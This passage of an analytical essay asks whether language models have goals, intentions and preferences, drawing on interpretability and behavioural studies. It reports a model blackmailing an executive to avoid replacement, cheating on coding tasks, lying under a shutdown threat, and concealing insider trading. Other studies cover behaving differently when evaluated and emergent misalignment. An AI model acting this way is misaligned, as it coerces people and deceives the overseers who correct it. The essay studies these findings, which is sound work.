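If two activities had started with equal scores, steering that raised one by 212 points would lead the model to choose it about 77% of the time, while steering that lowered it by 303 points would lead the model to choose it about 15% of the time. Across the 35 emotions the researchers tried, those that correlated most strongly with preferences also had the largest effects under steering.

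This is good evidence that emotion vectors help cause the preferences the model states, but it doesn't show how. Steering at the name of an activity could make the model favour that activity, or make it process the name as if it stood for something nicer. The second would be like telling an employee that the filing comes with free cake, after which she may choose the filing without any change in what she wants. The model also only said which activity it preferred, without having to carry any out.

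Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, also describes effects on behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and finds out that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of these scenarios, though the released version rarely does. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. Steering with "desperate" also increased cheating on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Sometimes the model's written reasoning remained composed while the vector pushed the model towards a shortcut.

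A user who said that the model cheated because it was desperate would be partly right about the cause, even if the text showed no desperation. This supports the view that at least some psychological descriptions of chatbots pick out derived causes, and counts against the view that they only ever reflect the observer's habits. Sofroniew and colleagues call states like this desperation functional emotions, and say that they do not imply any feeling.

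Emotions are still different from goals. Moderate steering with the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. If the vector had represented the goal of keeping the job, strengthening it should not have made the model give up that leverage. Anger often affects people in the same way, changing what they do without reliably serving anything they want.

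It is also unclear whose emotions these are. According to Anthropic, the vectors mostly represent whatever emotion matters for the text at that point. If Claude writes a story about a frightened child, they represent the child's fear, and afterwards they may represent the Assistant's own reactions again. The researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that amounted to a mood, although the network can use its activations from earlier tokens. This fits Marks and colleagues' suggestion that a network represents the Assistant with much the same machinery it uses for other characters. A state can influence what the Assistant says for a sentence or two without being a steady desire that would explain a long conversation.

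### A model that finds its way through a grid

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to study a goal, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a square grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15.

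About 97% of the model's moves were the best available on the smallest grids, and about 79% were on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just repeating moves that suited one layout. When a locked door blocked the route, it always fetched the key first. It therefore used different means when the situation required them, as we would expect of something that pursues a goal.

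However, when the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its bad moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the instruction to reach the goal competed with an association from training, since keys in games usually help. Goldstein and Levinstein hesitated to credit models with desires because of similar competing tendencies.

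The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The best probe identified about 70% of the squares. It placed the model and the goal near their true positions but showed the walls only vaguely. If the decoded map had been accurate, an average of 82.5% of the moves would have been the best available, as would 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues infer that many of the mistakes came from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

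This is the right kind of question, but the answer is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Any inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right, so we need to know how often a map with random errors would do so. The decoded map also predicted the moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did. It may be an imprecise copy of what the model used.

Another probe was used to predict the model's plan, meaning its upcoming moves. It predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time using activations from after the model had written out its reasoning, compared with 42% using activations from before. For longer plans, the earlier activations gave better predictions, but the probe still got the first five moves all correct only 7% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 0.1% of the time, but that is a low standard because a path across a grid often repeats the same move.

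The researchers also did not show that the decoded map or plan controls the model's moves. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had worked, did not change the moves. Replacing them in every layer did, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. The first of these is much like giving the model a different grid, and the second is close to copying in the answer. The model's behaviour in this study fits a goal well, and the probes found information that pursuing such a goal would require, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses this information to choose its moves.

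This gap may not matter much to an interpretivist. If "it is trying to reach the goal square" predicts the model's moves across many grids, the model has a goal in Dennett's sense, regardless of what researchers find with probes. Someone who thinks a goal is an internal cause will want the missing experiment.

### Whether any of these states are intentions

Function vectors are some of the best candidates for a state inside a model that guides its output and resembles an intention. Suppose a prompt gives several words with their opposites and then a new word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* shows that a small number of attention heads carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task (here, "give the opposite"). When researchers insert this vector into an unrelated prompt that contains no examples, the model still performs the task. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) suggests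 that function vectors may play some of the role of intentions in guiding action. They seem to specify something to be done, whereas a belief represents how things are.

In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams compares states inside language models with five features of human intentions. He considers function vectors and output features, such as the one for "rabbit", which directly raise or lower the scores of tokens. Friedman and Duede (2026) set out his argument in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*.

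| Feature of an intention | Human example | Do the states in models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| It has the function of making its content come true | Intending to call a friend leads to a call | Plausibly |
| It can concern something some way off | Intending to travel next month | To a degree, at least ten tokens ahead |
| Its content can be abstract | Intending to buy milk, whatever the brand | Yes |
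| It involves commitment | Having decided, she stops weighing the options | Doubtful |
| It plays a part in wider planning | A trip rules out a dinner on the same day | Only partly |

Williams bases his doubts about commitment on the couplets, where one word can keep influencing the line while the model is writing toward a different rhyme. A person who had decided on one word would normally have put the other aside. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions at all, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

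Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan. A couple who intend to eat at a popular restaurant might pick one on a street with several others, in case it is full. The alternative affects how they carry out their intention, but they still have the intention. This is a fair objection to Williams's reason for doubt, but it doesn't show that the model is committed to anything, because a rival word would have the same influence even if the model had not settled on either word.

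To decide between these readings, we would have to see how the model responds when circumstances change. Friedman and Duede complain more broadly that researchers too often stop before doing this, once they have found a state in the activations and checked it against a list of features that beliefs or desires are supposed to have. They consider such methods fragile because the same internal evidence can fit several different mental states.

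Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it for a practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. A probe that reads "innocent" might succeed in both cases. We tell belief from acceptance by varying the situation, for instance by asking the lawyer whether she would lend the client her car. A belief should respond to new evidence but stay much the same when the stakes change, while acceptance depends more on its purpose.

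Research on function vectors gives this complaint some support. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The two vectors were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Other vectors represented the concept more consistently across formats. A researcher who used only one format might therefore mistake a state that drives one kind of answer for the model's general grasp of the task.

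Friedman and Duede would start from behaviour instead. They would observe a model across many conversations while varying its training and instructions, the type of request, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. Their example comes from research on electric fish. Scientists had studied how the fish responded to electrical signals that covered the whole body. They realised that prey produce much narrower signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they used narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

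Nobody can establish a model's goal from a single prompt. But it goes too far to suggest that we can answer most of the pressing questions without asking what is happening inside the model. Claude's reasoning was composed while the "desperate" vector was pushing it to cheat, which would have misled anyone who had only the text. Two models could also behave alike in every setting that researchers had tried and still be pursuing different goals.

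The strongest evidence for a goal would combine the two approaches, and the rhyme experiments come closest. In the models that plan backwards, changing the target changes the words leading up to it, and those words also depend on the previous line. The target is a goal only in a thin sense, since it is a sound or a word a few tokens away and the prompt had asked for a rhyme. The result supports the claim that agency is a derived cause, but only for targets of this kind. Like any steering result, it does not support the claim that agency is irreducible.

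Something similar might be possible in the grid world. If researchers could find the state that represents the goal square, they could change it to represent another square without changing the text. They could then move the walls and see whether the model found a new route to the new square. If it did so on many grids, it would be hard to deny that the state was working as a goal, because the moves would depend on the state and would change as needed to reach the square.

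## What each view predicts about conversation, and the tests

Anyone can test how a chatbot behaves in conversation, whereas changing a network's activations requires access to the network. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to think of an animal for her to guess. If the chatbot is an agent like a human player, it should pick an animal and stick to it. We might also expect it to disown statements falsely attributed to it, have steady preferences, keep the same character through a long conversation, and act on the values it professes.

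People often fail these tests, so a single failure would not show that a chatbot isn't an agent. But each view predicts different successes and failures, so the results can help us choose between the views.

### What to expect on each view

The view that agents are irreducible causes implies nothing about any of the five points, because it concerns what causes an action, not which actions agents perform. An irreducible agent could be fickle, forgetful or dishonest. This is a minor weakness in a theory of human action, since Chisholm was trying to explain responsibility rather than predict behaviour. It is a bigger weakness when the theory is applied to language models, because the arguments from responsibility and from the experience of acting apply poorly to them, and behaviour was the likeliest remaining source of evidence.

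If agency is a status that people confer, they might withdraw it from a chatbot that kept breaking its word, since Anicker and colleagues think people monitor how agents use the licence this status gives them. This view doesn't predict what the chatbot will write, but it doesn't need to, because it is a theory about people.

Mallory's theory of make-believe is similar. It can be fictional that a chatbot has thought of an animal without there being any particular animal it has thought of, just as a novelist can write that a conjuror is thinking of a card without specifying which. So the theory fits equally well whether the chatbot has chosen a giraffe or nothing at all.

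The other views give us more to test.

| | Internal states cause the replies | Agency is a pattern in behaviour | The network plays a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret choice | An early state settles the later answers | The answers fit a single choice | The model makes up the choice when asked |
| A word someone else inserted | The model can disown it by consulting its earlier states | Disowning it fits the model's other behaviour | The model judges from the text what its character would say |
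| Preferences | The same state guides choices in many settings | One set of desires predicts choices in many settings | They show up mainly when the character is speaking |
| Character | It changes when the states behind it change | It is steady enough to be worth describing | It follows the conversation |
| Avowed values and conduct | They agree if the same states produce both | They agree, or one interpretation explains why not | They agree if both belong to the same role |

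The claim that internal states of some kind cause the replies is too general to test by itself, so much of the first column is conditional. Researchers can test more specific claims, such as that a chatbot says its animal has a long neck because it chose a giraffe at the start, so this isn't a serious weakness.

An interpretivist also has to propose particular beliefs and desires before she can predict anything, and she risks revising them after every failed prediction. If the chatbot seems to have chosen a giraffe but then says it was a horse, she could suggest that it changed its mind or wanted to prolong the game. Either explanation might be true, but an interpretation that has to be revised every few turns predicts very little, and by Dennett's standard it would hardly pick out a real pattern.

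The role-play view makes the boldest prediction about secret choices, and it is also the easiest one to check.

### Thinking of an object

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, discuss a game of Twenty Questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. They conclude that it never chose an object and was making up answers that agreed with the earlier ones. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a version of the game for classrooms, compares the chatbot's game to a variant described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which there is no object at the start and the questions gradually create one.

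The regenerated answers alone don't quite prove the point, because the model might have settled on a giraffe and the sampling might then have picked a less likely word. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives a stronger argument from an experiment with two open models. The prompt told each model to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then contained the same text and had the same activations, so nothing in the model could distinguish a run in which it had chosen option 3 from one in which it had chosen option 8. The model could still have favoured one option in every run, but when Shkolnikov asked which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

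Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a way to test for a choice without asking a model to reveal it. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model picks a number x and answers honestly, it says yes to the number i only when x = i, so

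Σᵢ P(yes to i) = Σᵢ P(x = i) = 1

For example, a model that picked 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest would say yes to 7 at a rate of 0.6 and to 3 at a rate of 0.4, which add up to 1. But 11 of the 17 models had totals below 0.05, because they denied almost every number. The largest Llama 3.1 model's total was about 1.2, which is too high for a model with one number in mind. Models said yes most often to 7, which is also the number that people tend to pick.

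A total of 1 would not show that a model had chosen a number, because a model that said yes at random one time in ten would get the same total. One version of GPT-4o came close, at 1.09, but its total was 2.18 when it had three numbers to choose from and 0.08 when it had 20. A model that had picked a number and always lied about it could also get a very low total, though it would be odd for so many models to lie in a harmless game.

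### Why contradictions are a poor test

Huang and colleagues also had models pick an object and answer up to 250 questions that compared it with other things, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and finished only 13.5% of games without a contradiction. They take this as a sign that it had no object in mind. But when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings of weight, length and so on, it still finished only 27.5% of games without one. Most of the contradictions probably came from poor comparisons or losing track of a long list of questions.

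Consistent answers are also weak evidence that a model has made a choice. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (Badola, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Pro avoided contradictions in 95.5% of its games of Twenty Questions. A model that improvised well could do the same by checking each answer against the ones before it.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tested models during the game. After each turn, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, which of ten candidates it had selected, so that the question did not affect the game. The reported candidate changed at least once in almost every game. GPT-4o's changed on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and on 23% when they were other things. Its temperature was 0, so the questions and answers added each turn, rather than sampling, must have caused most of these changes.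 Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not do reliably better.

Luo and colleagues describe this as drift in a model's internal beliefs. Shkolnikov argues that there was no belief to drift, because the model made a new choice each time the researchers asked. When Shkolnikov's prompt stated which option was the secret, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. This reply is convincing because the result shows that the models could keep a secret but did not have one until it appeared in the text.

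### Somewhere to keep the secret

Shanahan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot could solve the problem by recording its object in a monologue hidden from the user. Many models now reason in private before they reply, but standard chat software discards that reasoning before the next turn.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, tested what happens when the software keeps it. In one game, a model picked a secret word and the player guessed letters. In another, the model played a patient with a secret illness, as it might for a medical student. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. They asked one copy to reveal the secret and asked each of the others about one of five candidates that fitted the conversation so far. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed. Each figure below is the percentage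 of 50 games that a model passed.

| Model | Hangman, reasoning discarded | Hangman, reasoning kept | Illness, reasoning discarded | Illness, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 94 | 2 | 66 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 82 | 26 | 54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4 | 94 | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12 | 98 | 14 | 82 |

In Hangman, a short private note that the model rewrote each turn worked about as well and took up roughly a tenth of the space. Whether a chatbot can commit to a secret word therefore depends largely on the software around the network. But Qwen3 32B did badly in the illness game even with its reasoning, so a private record is not always enough.

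Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that no chatbot can keep its secret both fixed and hidden if it can use only the public conversation. Suppose the board shows A _ _ L E, which fits both "apple" and "angle", and the player guesses P. The right reply depends on which word is the secret. But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the probability of each reply is the same whichever word is the secret, and the chatbot cannot be certain to reply correctly in both.

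The proof assumes that the secret could be either word when the public text is the same. A chatbot that always played as though the word were "apple" would keep its secret fixed without any private memory. So the proof rules out only a hidden choice that differs from one run to another without leaving any trace in the text.

This explains how a model can plan a rhyme but not think of a number. The first line of a couplet helps determine the planned word, so the activations can carry the plan forward. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) likewise finds that, within a single reply, a model's answer tends to settle before the model starts writing it, even when the answer is wrong. But if every run has the same text, the activations cannot record which of ten numbers the model picked.

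The failures in these games are therefore weak evidence against agency in general, because a person with severe amnesia would also have to write down a secret word but could still choose one. The failures are much better evidence against the narrower claim that a chatbot without private memory has chosen a number when it says it has. Usually it hasn't, so anyone who explains its later answers by that choice is wrong about what caused them. An interpretivist should agree, because "it has a giraffe in mind" does not predict what the chatbot will say when the user regenerates the answer.

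A choice can strongly affect a model's later answers once it is in the text. When Shkolnikov let the models pick an option by sampling and added it to the conversation, their later answers favoured that option in about 99% of cases. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines a related effect, in which a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is physically demanding, sways its answer to another. Within each model, the influence ran mainly through a single direction in the activations, which was the same across topics. Removing that direction left at most 17% of the influence, while removing a random one left most of it. A model's earlier words can therefore commit it to later ones through a state that researchers can find and change, as we would expect if commitment is a derived cause.

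### Disowning an inserted word

Some software lets users write part of a chatbot's reply. Lindsey (2026) used this feature to test Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called it an accident.

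The model could have worked this out from the conversation, because "bread" was an odd response to the sentence. To find out whether it also relied on its earlier activations, Lindsey repeated the test and added a pattern for "bread" to the activations while the model was reading the sentence, before the inserted word. This made the model less likely to call the word an accident. In one example, it said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason, which it admitted was strange.

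Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Planting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the result was not simply due to disturbing the activations. Planting the right concept later, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant to say the word, did not work either. Lindsey concludes that the model was consulting its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own.

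This counts against the idea that a chatbot decides what to disown only by reading the conversation and working out what its character would say. The conversation was the same with and without the planted concept, but the answers differed.

It is less clear that the model consulted an intention. The planted pattern may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" was a sensible response and the model had no reason to disown it. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, but it could do that and still be wrong about the sentence's subject. We could test this by asking the model what the sentence was about. Lindsey also says that such abilities are unreliable and that fairly simple mechanisms might explain them. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and weaker in other models.

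People can make a similar mistake. Wegner and Wheatley's *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999) reported an experiment in which participants came to believe they had intended something they had been forced to do. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Mind's Self-Portrait*, a participant and someone secretly working for the researchers both rested their fingers on a small board on top of a computer mouse. The secret helper could force the cursor to stop at a particular picture. If the participant had been led to think of that picture just beforehand, she was more likely to feel that she had meant to stop there.

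Wegner and Wheatley think we feel that we willed an action when a thought comes shortly before it, matches it, and is its only obvious cause. Lindsey's results fit this pattern. The planted concept made the model more likely to say it had meant the word only when the concept came before the word and matched it. The model also had no other obvious explanation, since nobody had told it that someone else had written the word.

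The participant had her hand on the mouse, so she was partly right to feel involved, whereas the model had no part in producing "bread". But in both cases the claim to have meant something was an inference that outsiders could manipulate. This shows that "I meant to say that" can depend on a real earlier state and still be false. It doesn't show that intentions never cause what people do, because an inference that can be manipulated may still be right most of the time.

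### Preferences

Marks and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. In one prompt, a user says that the Assistant must calculate the chance of rolling a total of 7 with two dice if a coin lands heads, and help with a mass poisoning if it lands tails. The prompt stops just before the result of the toss, while it is still the user's turn.

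Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues then tried 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model liked with each of five it disliked, and running each pair with the sides of the coin both ways round. The model mostly favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. The base model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

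If preferences belonged only to a character, we would not expect them to influence the user's coin. Marks and colleagues suggest how different versions of their persona selection model could explain such an influence. The network itself might have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it might have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits might carry over to the other characters the network writes. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

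It also doesn't show that the model was trying to avoid the task. Post-training may simply have made it less likely to write anything that leads towards harmful text. Someone could test this by telling the model that the Assistant will do whichever task loses the toss. A model acting on its preference should then write "tails", because that would now avoid the poisoning task, while a model with a habit of steering away from harmful words might still write "heads". Kenton and colleagues proposed the same sort of test for the mouse on the ice.

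Another experiment by Shkolnikov found much less steady preferences. The two models played an automated trader that had acted on inside information, and then had to say whether they had received any. Shkolnikov measured the probability of a denial before sampling. It was higher when the models' manager did not already know about the tip, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The models seem to have favoured denial partly because it could mislead her.

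But the size of this effect depended a lot on the wording. For Gemma it was 59 points when the question was worded positively and 8 when it was worded negatively, and for Qwen it was 25 and 1. Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability seems justified, since a steady wish to hide the truth from the manager should not depend so much on phrasing. In a comparison that Shkolnikov treats as exploratory, telling the trader to maximise its returns also made denial more likely even when a denial would lose it money, whereas a trader that was pursuing returns would have adapted.

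### Character in long conversations

Marks and colleagues describe research by Lu and others on the "Assistant axis", a direction in a network's activations that tracks how much the current character resembles an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one end, near helpful and professional human characters. When the researchers steered models towards the other end, the models seemed to forget that they were AI assistants. Some conversations, particularly emotional ones, could also move the activations away from the Assistant's end without any steering, and the models then behaved less like the Assistant.

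Shanahan and colleagues had predicted this sort of change. They think the opening prompt only sketches a character, which the rest of the conversation can add to or overwrite. But the steering results also support the view that character is a derived cause, because moving the model along the axis changed how it behaved. A user who says after a long, emotional conversation that the chatbot "isn't itself" may be describing a real change inside the network.

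Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the secret object in Twenty Questions, which the chatbot never settles on. The comparison fits base models, which they were mainly writing about, better than it fits today's chatbots. A user who regenerates a reply may get a different secret object but will usually get the same polite Assistant. Post-training has built much of that character into the weights, so it is there at the start of every conversation. In this respect, the character is more like the secret number of a chatbot that always picks 7. The chatbot doesn't need private memory to keep track of it, because it is the same in every run.

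The axis also exists in base models, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble the Assistant. So post-training apparently did not have to create the character from nothing.

Sometimes the Assistant character disappears. Marks and colleagues mention that when people had a chatbot repeat a word such as "company" many times, its output eventually turned into text like its training data. We would expect a human actor who stopped performing to speak as herself, but this model produced other kinds of text. That is weak evidence against a hidden agent with its own aims behind the Assistant, because such an agent might have no reason to reveal itself when a user asks for the same word over and over.

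### What chatbots profess and what they do

Chatbots sometimes contradict themselves within a single reply. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", it confirmed in its private reasoning that the sum was right, but it began its reply with "No" and called the sum incorrect before reversing itself and apologising. A belief that the sum was right would explain the reasoning and the correction, but not the "No". Marks and colleagues put this down to a strong bias towards answering no to simple arithmetic questions.

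They suggest that the network was trying to portray a character with conflicting traits, who is good at arithmetic but says no to questions that look like tricks. This may be correct, but if every strange reply can be explained as a bad performance of a sensible character, no strange reply can count against the theory that there is such a character. The explanation would be more convincing if it predicted which other questions would cause the same problem.

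Other false replies come only from sampling. Shkolnikov asked models simple questions about a log in the prompt. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about a fifth of the sampled answers were false, and this happened even when the model had given the true answer a higher probability. So before concluding that a chatbot says one thing and believes another, we should check whether it would usually say the same thing again.

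Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, looked for lies in a version of Twenty Questions where three models had to write down their object at every turn. They made several copies of each game near its end and asked the model about a different object in each copy. In the ordinary game, none of the models denied every object. When told that losing would mean immediate shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash denied all of them in 27% of games and Qwen3 235B in 42%, while GPT-4o never did.

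Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception. The denials seem to be a response to the threat, because a prompt that mentioned only losing produced them in about 1% of games or fewer. But each model wrote down its object again at every turn, so it could have switched to a different object when asked the question. Switching would break the rule against changing objects, but it is different from lying about the object it had, and counting denials does not distinguish the two.

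Disagreement between a model's values and its conduct would matter more outside games. For example, a model might take a harmful action during a security task. When researchers ask it about such an action separately, it says the action would be harmful. But it still takes the action when they rerun the task, and does so just as often if they tell it that the victim is a real person who has nothing to do with the task.

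An interpretivist might say that this model knows the action is harmful but cares more about finishing its task. People behave like this too, and we don't conclude that they have no values. But if the model were weighing harm against its task, we would expect it to hold back more after learning that the victim was real. It doesn't, so this interpretation is doubtful unless the model disbelieves the researchers.

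On the role-play view, the model plays a thoughtful adviser when asked about ethics and a determined attacker when given a security task, which would explain why the two disagree. If so, the model might behave better when the question and the task come in the same conversation. Researchers could test this by asking the model whether an action would be harmful and then giving it the task, with its answer still in the text. The results of *Written Once, Read Differently* give reason to expect that the answer would have some influence, though a judgement about harm might affect an action less than it would affect another answer.

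If internal states cause the replies, the judgement and the action may come from different states, as happened when Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers one way and described using a different method. Researchers could look for the state behind the model's judgement and strengthen it while the model works on the task. If the model then refused for the reason it had given earlier, the judgement would be able to guide its actions but would normally be too weak to do so. If the model carried on as before, we could infer very little about how it would act from its statement that the action was harmful.

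## How attributions of agency shape later outputs

Suppose a user reads several replies from a chatbot and decides that it is trying to flatter her. Her opinion cannot have helped cause those replies, because she formed it by reading them. But if she then types "stop trying to please me", her description of the chatbot becomes part of the text from which the network generates its next reply. The *Human–LLM Asymmetry* post said that people attribute agency after the fact. That is true of the output they are describing, but their attributions can still affect later output.

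### Treating a chatbot as if it had an agenda

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults chatted with a companion chatbot called Day, typically over several weeks. They exchanged an average of 168 messages with it over about nine sessions. They didn't know that Day was given goals for each conversation. Before each session, one model read the participant's whole chat history and wrote these goals and a psychological profile. A second model wrote Day's replies with both in its prompt. In some weeks the prompt also included instructions to pursue subjects in depth, and in others to get bored and change the subject.

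Eleven participants said Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, and twelve changed their behaviour because of how Day behaved. One man stopped telling it absurd stories because he felt he was being mean to someone. A woman began to answer its questions with questions, "so that he would work for me, not me for him".

Each change could affect Day's later replies directly, as part of the conversation, and indirectly, through the history that shaped the next session's goals. One participant felt uneasy about talking with an AI and gave short answers. Day reacted by changing the subject, which made her more uneasy.

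The participants' beliefs about Day could influence what they wrote even when those beliefs were false. One participant thought Day had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, but its prompt at the time included an instruction not to dig. After the researchers revealed how Day worked, three participants laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to try to influence it.

Yun and colleagues relied mainly on interviews and had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how people would have written to a chatbot they thought had no aims. They also did not measure how much the participants' beliefs changed Day's replies. A better test would ask a model the same questions with and without a sentence that attributes an aim to it.

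Blunter wording has an effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt to tell four chat models to act evil, and another model rated the harmfulness of their answers at 50 out of 100 on average. But that prompt was an order as well as a description, so we can infer little from the result about the effect of a user merely assuming that a chatbot wants something.

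### Descriptions in the training text

Descriptions can also influence a model before any conversation begins. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, and then asked the model to reply as Pangolin. After training on the same few descriptions repeated hundreds of times, the model behaved as described in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training. After training on many paraphrases instead, it answered in German as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. Models also recalled descriptions more reliably than they acted on them.

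Marks and colleagues mention a later experiment in which the training documents described the model itself. According to the documents, Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes about what kind of data a program handles) to its code only during evaluations. After training, the model added the hints when it could tell that someone was evaluating it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training language models on descriptions of AI systems that seek power, deceive people or resist shutdown. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

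Each test question described a situation and offered two actions. The misaligned action would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for example by avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model had read | Situations in the documents | Other situations |
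|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Stories about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to situations the stories did not cover. The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is much weaker, because their effect was small and did not extend to other situations, and because random guessing would select the misaligned action 50% of the time. The model trained on little text about AI still chose the misaligned action on 31% of the first set of questions, so descriptions of AI are probably not the only source of such choices.

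Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on text about good AI selected the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about bad AI also selected it less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

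These models were small, each was trained only once, and they chose between two written options rather than taking actions. It is also unclear what they learned from the good stories, many of which described an AI considering the bad action and explained why it chose the other one. The models may have learned that AI assistants have good characters, or only which kind of option is the right answer. Training them on the same stories about people instead of AI systems would help to separate these explanations. If their choices as an AI improved just as much, the attribution to AI would explain little of the improvement.

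### A network that works out who is speaking

In those experiments, people or other models wrote the descriptions. A network may also form its own representation of the character whose words it is writing.

The evidence comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who found that training a model on insecure code makes it hostile in general, though much less so if the training requests ask for such code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

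Marks and colleagues' explanation, that the training is evidence about the Assistant's character, works like Bayes' rule:

odds of malice afterwards = odds of malice before × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | helpful)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network initially assigns a 1% chance to the Assistant being malicious and a 99% chance to it being helpful. A malicious character deliberately writes flawed code half the time, and a helpful one does so by mistake 1% of the time. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the chance of malice is about 34% after one example and 96% after two. But if the user has asked for a flawed program, both characters are equally likely to write one, and the chance stays at 1%.

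Training adjusts weights to make the flawed code more probable, without carrying out this calculation. Strengthening the network's representation of a malicious speaker may be one way to do that. If so, something very like an attribution of character, made by the network rather than by an observer, helps to produce the output.

Nadaf tested this on a model with 14 billion weights. The model read the same replies twice, once after a prompt that called the speaker dangerously reckless and once after one that called the speaker cautious. Since the replies were the same, the differences in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to find a small set of directions in the activations.

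When Nadaf removed these directions throughout training on bad advice, misaligned answers on other subjects fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, which had not been trained on bad advice, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. So a state that represents how someone has described a speaker can change what the model says.

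However, the removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. It may have kept the model from portraying any reckless speaker, which would make the result less specific than it looks. And when Nadaf trained the same model on insecure code, requesting the code did not reduce misalignment. Models trained on unrequested insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on requested insecure code did so 4.5 to 8.0% of the time.

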